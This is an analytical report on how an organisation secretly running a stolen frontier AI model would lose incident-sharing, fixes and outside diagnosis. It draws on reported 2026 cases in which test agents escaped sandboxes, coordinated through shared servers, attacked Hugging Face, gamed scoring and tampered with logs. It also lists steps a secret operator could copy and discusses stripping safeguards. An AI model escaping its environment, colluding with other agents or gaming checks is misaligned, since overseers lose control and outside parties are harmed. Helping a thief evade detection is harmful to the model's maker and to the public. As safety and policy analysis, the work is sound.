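Six affected runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500. Suppose another operator had made 5,000 similar runs. If each run carried the same independent risk, the Poisson formula for rare events would give it a 19% chance of at least one such run:

1 − e^(−5,000/23,500) ≈ 0.19

But four of the six runs used the same scenario and attacked the same company. If a fictional name in a scenario matches a real one, every run of it can go wrong in the same way, so the four runs are closer to one accident than to four. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or one in 47,000, and lowers the operator's chance to about 10%. Three events are also too few for a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval puts the operator's chance between about 2% and 27%.

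The answer also depends heavily on which runs are counted. Seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts is one in about 69 million, but nothing of this kind could have happened in a great many of those transcripts. Irregular counted only its own advanced simulations, and at its upper limit of one in 10,000, the operator's chance would be 39%. In AISI's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or one in 12.

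Even incidents at different labs may not be independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four Anthropic incidents as a single problem in the supply chain for tests, because one partner, Irregular, built all the environments. An operator that had never used those environments would have faced no risk from that fault, while one that ran the scenario with the mistaken name would have faced far more than average. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. OpenAI's and Meta's cases added little evidence of one because they also involved Irregular. The AISI and Epoch cases, which happened without Irregular, added more.

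The 10% is the chance that an operator had an incident somewhere in its records. The chance that it had also noticed the incident is smaller, since Anthropic had four and had noticed none before 23 July.

### Complaints about delay

Critics said the labs took too long both to notice their incidents and to report them. The newsletter mtslive pointed out that AISI raised a security alert about 12 hours after its test ended. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team had spotted unusual data transfers leaving its systems. OpenAI took about a week to notice its incident, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Detection was arguably harder for AISI, because its agents were allowed to use the internet and their traffic alone did not prove that anything was wrong.

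A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) on 7 August questioned whether Meta's containment and real-time detection were adequate.

The strongest complaint about reporting concerned the German wiki, which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over and used as a message board. OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* adds that OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until the agency had made it public. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a report on the episode, told Axios (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026) that OpenAI should have reported it immediately and should report later incidents faster and in much more detail.

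Irregular also waited to publish its own account until the customers involved had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. The delay probably did other labs little harm, because Anthropic had already described the open connection and the mistaken name.

Anthropic published a week after it began looking, and it blames that haste for the transcripts it missed and its overconfident claims about what the models believed. The July post was still worth publishing, because OpenAI and Meta might have gone on using a faulty test if Anthropic had waited until September to tell anyone. INPO likewise sent nuclear plants early notices before it had finished its analysis.

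### Which steps a secret operator could copy

A secret operator that read these posts could have:

- searched its own transcripts in two stages, first for traces of internet access and then by having a model read whatever the first stage picked out;
- checked whether each supposedly sealed test machine could reach the internet;
- looked up every fictional name again before each run, since somebody may have registered it since the last one;
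- told its models exactly which systems were part of the exercise;
- run the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic released, through its own monitors to see whether they raised an alarm.

The posts would have been even more useful to an operator running a stolen copy of Mythos 5, because they included a risk estimate for that model. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

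A secret operator could not have received the partner's notice. Irregular could warn OpenAI because OpenAI was a customer, and the repair protected everyone who used the environment. A secret operator would more likely build its own tests, and there would be no other customers to find the mistakes in them.

A secret operator also could not have worked openly with the people its model had harmed. Anthropic offered to help the organisations its model had reached with repairs, and gave the package registry technical details so its staff could look for related activity. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Epoch and Trajectory Labs could agree to move the tests to a copy of the website because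 each knew who the other was by the morning after the first probes.

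## What the operator of a secret AI model loses

An organisation that steals a frontier AI model gets a working system, but not the people who know its faults. Suppose an organisation (the holder) has copied a model's weights from the developer (the maker) and must hide that it has the model. The holder runs the model on its own computers, mostly as an agent that writes and tests software.

Nobody seems to have studied what the operator of a secret AI model loses by having to stay silent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, examines how developers could prevent theft of their models' weights, but not how to plan for the aftermath. It found that a thief would need only two other things to use the weights. These are the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture,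 which the thief might infer from the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the research group Apollo Research, covers only companies' internal use of models they developed, and sets theft aside. The evidence therefore comes from known AI companies, and applying it to a hidden operator is partly guesswork.

No well-documented case exactly matches an operator who secretly holds a copy of a model. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, but those models ended up online for anyone to download. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a small group that used a restricted Anthropic model without permission. A contractor's employee got them in through Anthropic's own services, so they could use the model but didn't have a copy of it.

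Theft of the weights is still plausible. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, cites a Financial Times report of December 2026 that placed both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which may not be enough to stop skilled hackers working for a state. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but Anthropic had acknowledged a similar weakness in August.

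### What the weights leave out

Much of what a developer knows about a model is not in the weights. RAND's follow-up to the 2024 work, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes know-how scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It notes that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. The holder would probably learn much less from the weights about which tests the model failed, or why the developer added a particular instruction.

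The holder also lacks most of what surrounds the model in the maker's products, such as standing instructions and the separate programs that block dangerous requests. It would have to build its own versions or do without. The rest of its loss depends on the channel:

| Channel | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published lessons | Nil, if the model is public | Documented |
| Pooled failure rates | Nil at present | Documented, since no AI network yet pools them |
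| Notices from shared suppliers | Partial | Documented |
| The maker's fixes | Partial, but large | Documented |
| The maker's private warnings | Total | Inference |
| Members-only detail | Total | Documented, but its value is unknown |
| Questions to peers | Total for anything specific to the model | Inference |
| Visits | Total | Documented |
| Calls from outsiders its agents have harmed | Total, unless they publish | Documented |
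| Other people's diagnosis of its failures | Total | Documented |

### Published reports, rates and suppliers

Labs sometimes publish enough for the operator of a secret model to act on. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a 37-page report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

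According to OpenAI, the break-in began on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried to break into the server that supplied its software packages. It failed but found that it could leave a file there. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes there and answered, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. The operator of a secret model could immediately check whether its own agents can write to a place that other agents read, and whether any of their tasks are impossible.

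This works only if the maker or somebody else has written about the model. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A holder that took a model at that stage would at first have no published reports on it.

The operator of a secret model can also use published failure rates, which can be more informative than its own short record. AI companies do not pool their failures and hours of use, so a publicly known operator has no better figures. If a network started to collect this data for members only, the secret operator would miss out on it but could still use the published rates.

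How much help a secret operator can get from a supplier depends on whether the supplier needs to know about the model. The package server that OpenAI's agents attacked was Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and later helped it reproduce the flaws and check the patches. A secret operator that runs Artifactory should be able to install such patches like any other customer, without mentioning AI. But Irregular could warn OpenAI only because it knew whose models had taken the test.

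### The maker's fixes and warnings

A company that uses a model on the maker's computers gets many improvements without doing anything. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July 2026, it wrote that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its test models did. The operator of a secret model gets none of these safeguards with the weights, and nobody else updates the ones it builds.

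The maker can also learn from all its customers. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems its models run on. The maker would not be able to see the holder's copy, so if the copy failed in a new way, the maker would not learn of the failure or fix it for the holder or anyone else.

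Withdrawing a model is the strongest fix. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and had locked up the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. A maker cannot withdraw a copy it does not control, as PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights* points out, so someone who had stolen that research model could have gone on running it.

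In that case the thief would at least have known of the danger, because OpenAI had announced the break-in. A maker might instead quietly withdraw a model after a worrying internal test, or tell only its largest customers about a fault while repairing it. Such private warnings probably happen, but the public accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents do not describe a maker warning its customers. OpenAI reported that the break-in had not affected its products, so its customers may not have needed a warning. GEC could warn India about cracked turbine blades because it knew who had bought them, but the maker of an AI model cannot privately warn a holder it does not know about.

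In return, the operator's own records stay relevant for longer, because its copy of the model changes only when the operator changes it. When a maker changes a model that runs on the maker's computers, customers have to find out whether their old tests still apply.

### Members, questions and visits

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities and threats under an agreement that a secret organisation cannot sign. The operator of a secret model gets none of this information, but outsiders cannot judge how much it is missing because the exchanges are confidential.

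The operator could ask a general question on an online forum, such as how to stop agents from sharing files, but it could not safely describe an unusual failure of its model and ask whether anyone else had seen it. There isn't much evidence that known labs ask each other such questions either. Published accounts show them warning suppliers and victims and reading one another's posts, but informal conversations between their engineers would leave no public trace.

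In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable models for a trial review of agents working inside the companies, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings. METR found that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", roughly a group of agents running without the company's permission, but that it would not have withstood serious security measures. METR plans to repeat the exercise, according to PulseAugur's *METR*, another summary.

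The operator of a secret model can read METR's general conclusion but cannot have its own agents examined. For now it misses less than a nuclear plant outside INPO would, because METR's staff do not run a competing lab whose daily practice they could compare with the operator's. It will miss more if labs give independent evaluators access to their internal systems, as Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan urged in December.

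### The call that identified OpenAI's agents

OpenAI learned from its victim that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By its own account, the two companies put the story together over five days:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face published a post about the attack.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
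- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. It got in touch again, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called that last exchange his favourite detail. The exchange also shows how little the public post had achieved. OpenAI had known about the attack for three days and was running the agents responsible, but it treated itself as a possible victim.

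The holder could not have had that conversation, because asking a victim to cancel its stolen passwords would mean admitting that the holder had them. It could search its logs for any attack that a victim describes in public. But a victim may not publish the server names and account details that settled the matter on 20 July, so the holder might read about an attack by its own agents and not recognise it.

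Known operators cannot count on such calls either, because a victim may not notice the break-in, as in Anthropic's cases.

### Someone else's diagnosis

A company can ask outsiders to work out why its model misbehaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation*. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

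The investigators depended on what OpenAI allowed. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to consider only 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. A commenter on the report's post on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. They had also used AI to read the transcripts, including a model that had taken part in the activity. A reply points out that OpenAI twice let them return for more information.

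Outside investigators can question the company's own explanation, even in a limited investigation. The operator of a secret model has to rely on its own staff and on logs that its agents may have altered. It can have a model read the logs, but the copied model may share the faults of the agents it is checking, so a model from a different developer would be safer.

Secrecy can also make the holder's own staff worse at diagnosis. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people have all of it, and they warn that dividing it strictly slows the work down. An organisation hiding a stolen model would have even more reason to divide knowledge this way. An engineer who saw an agent leave an odd file might then never learn that a colleague saw another agent read it.

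### Drift

As a copied model drifts from the original, reports about one apply less well to the other. They also differ somewhat from the start, because the copy runs without the maker's surrounding software. After the July incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during hacking tests could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

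Suppose that difference held for some other harmful action, and that customers of the product saw the action once in a million tasks. The rate for the bare copy would then be about one in 10,000. Over 20,000 tasks, its holder would have an 86% chance of seeing the action at least once, while a reader of the published rate would expect a chance of about 2%. OpenAI measured the factor for only one kind of behaviour in one kind of test, so the difference could be much smaller or larger elsewhere.

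The holder can widen the gap by training the copy further. Experience with published models shows that this is quick. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, AI safety researcher Casper counted 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. He said that current defences fail after dozens of training steps aimed at removing them. If the holder removed its copy's safeguards, it would learn almost nothing about the copy from a report that the original usually refuses a request.

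Training on the operator's own tasks could also create habits that nobody else has seen. In early July OpenAI closed the message board its agents had built. Within days, agents running a research model found another way to build one. OpenAI says this model was in training while the first board was open. That does not prove the model learned the habit there, but it suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on accidents of training that outsiders would not know about.

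New tools also add to the drift. Stix and colleagues point out that giving a system more resources and permissions broadens its risks and makes it harder to oversee. If the holder connects the copy to its own payment system while the maker's customers use theirs only to write code, those customers will have no payment failures to report.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A maker therefore has good reason to replace its models often, and its new reports will mostly concern the new ones. Old and new models can behave very differently. In Anthropic's replays of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action far more often than two newer models. Someone running a copy of Mythos 5 who read only about the newer models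 would be too confident in it.

Drift matters less for lessons about a model's surroundings. An impossible task, a shared server that agents can write to, or a test machine left online by mistake is dangerous with almost any capable agent. Some reports may even apply better to the copy after its holder removes the safeguards. OpenAI's agents had no production safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face, so their behaviour is a better guide to such a copy than the experience of ordinary customers.

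The holder could allow for drift by giving published failure rates less weight each time it changed the copy, but nobody has measured how much less weight they should get.

### The case for a large loss

The operator of a secret model loses a lot only if serious failures appear at other sites first, news of them is shared through channels the operator cannot use, and the operator would not have found the same faults alone.

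The last assumption has the best support. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often improve a released model when its problems become public, while internal use produces no such signals. Stix and colleagues similarly expect developers to discover the faults of internal systems mostly after something has gone wrong, because those systems have had less outside testing and fewer kinds of users, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. The holder would be in a worse position than these developers because it did not train the model.

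Even OpenAI, which trained its models itself, missed several signs that they were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to agents using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp how important the message board was, and 11 days later agents reached the internet by a new route.

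### The case for a small loss

OpenAI's mistakes also support the opposite view, that a secret operator loses nothing when nobody sends a warning. OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had outside advisers, known suppliers and every other channel that a secret operator lacks, but none of them is known to have warned it in June.

Companies are also publishing much of what they find. The confidential AI channels are young and return little to those who report, so an operator that reads the public reports carefully may know almost as much as a member. When a private warning later becomes public, the operator loses only the time in between. Anthropic told Irregular about the faulty tests on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. If an operator ran 1,000 similar tests a day, each with an independent one in 23,500 chance of an incident (the rate in Anthropic's records), a three-day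 delay would give it a 12% chance of at least one avoidable incident. A 30-day delay would raise that to 72%.

The operator of a capable secret model could use it to look for trouble without asking anyone. After the break-in, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, and Anthropic used AI agents to search its test transcripts. Hugging Face investigated the attack with open-weight models after the safeguards on some closed models wrongly treated its work as hacking.

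This case depends on labs continuing to publish, which is not certain. OpenAI disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after a news agency had made it public, and companies that fear lawsuits may write shorter reports. The case also depends on the holder keeping full logs, even though they are evidence of the theft, and on somebody reading them.

The argument that the operator loses little is stronger for faults in a model's surroundings, because public reports describe these faults well and they hardly depend on which version of the model is running. The operator is probably much worse off when the fault is in the model itself, because it then needs the maker's fixes and other people's experience with the same version. Public reports will cover that version less and less as the maker replaces it.

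### Partial ways in

The holder could report anonymously through a channel open to anyone. This might help other operators, but the holder would regain almost nothing, since it would get no answer and could not join the discussion. The main risk, as for any secret operator, is that the report reveals the copy. That risk is smaller if thousands of customers use the same model lawfully, since any of them could have reported a common failure. It grows if the copy has drifted from the original, because a report about a copy without its safeguards would not match anything a customer could have seen.

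An intermediary such as a lawyer or a security company could pass on a report without naming its source, as NASA does for pilots. Investigators could send questions back the same way, which would restore some two-way exchange for the holder. Irregular did something similar when it told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs, but it knew its clients, and they had broken no law by using their own models. An intermediary for the holder would know, or could guess, that it was helping a thief. Many would refuse, and if one agreed, a court might order it to reveal its client.

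A secret ally could restore the most of what the operator loses through secrecy. It could answer questions, compare odd events, send engineers to visit and offer a second opinion on a failure. Such an arrangement is easiest to imagine between two governments, as when American experts gave French weapon designers "negative guidance", telling them when an approach was wrong. The ally would be much more useful if it ran the same version of the model.

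The operator would have to trust the ally with the whole secret. The security specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and an ally adds a second group of people who might talk. An ally also adds little experience of rare failures. If a failure happens once in 50 operator-years, a second operator raises the chance of seeing it within three years only from about 6% to 11%.
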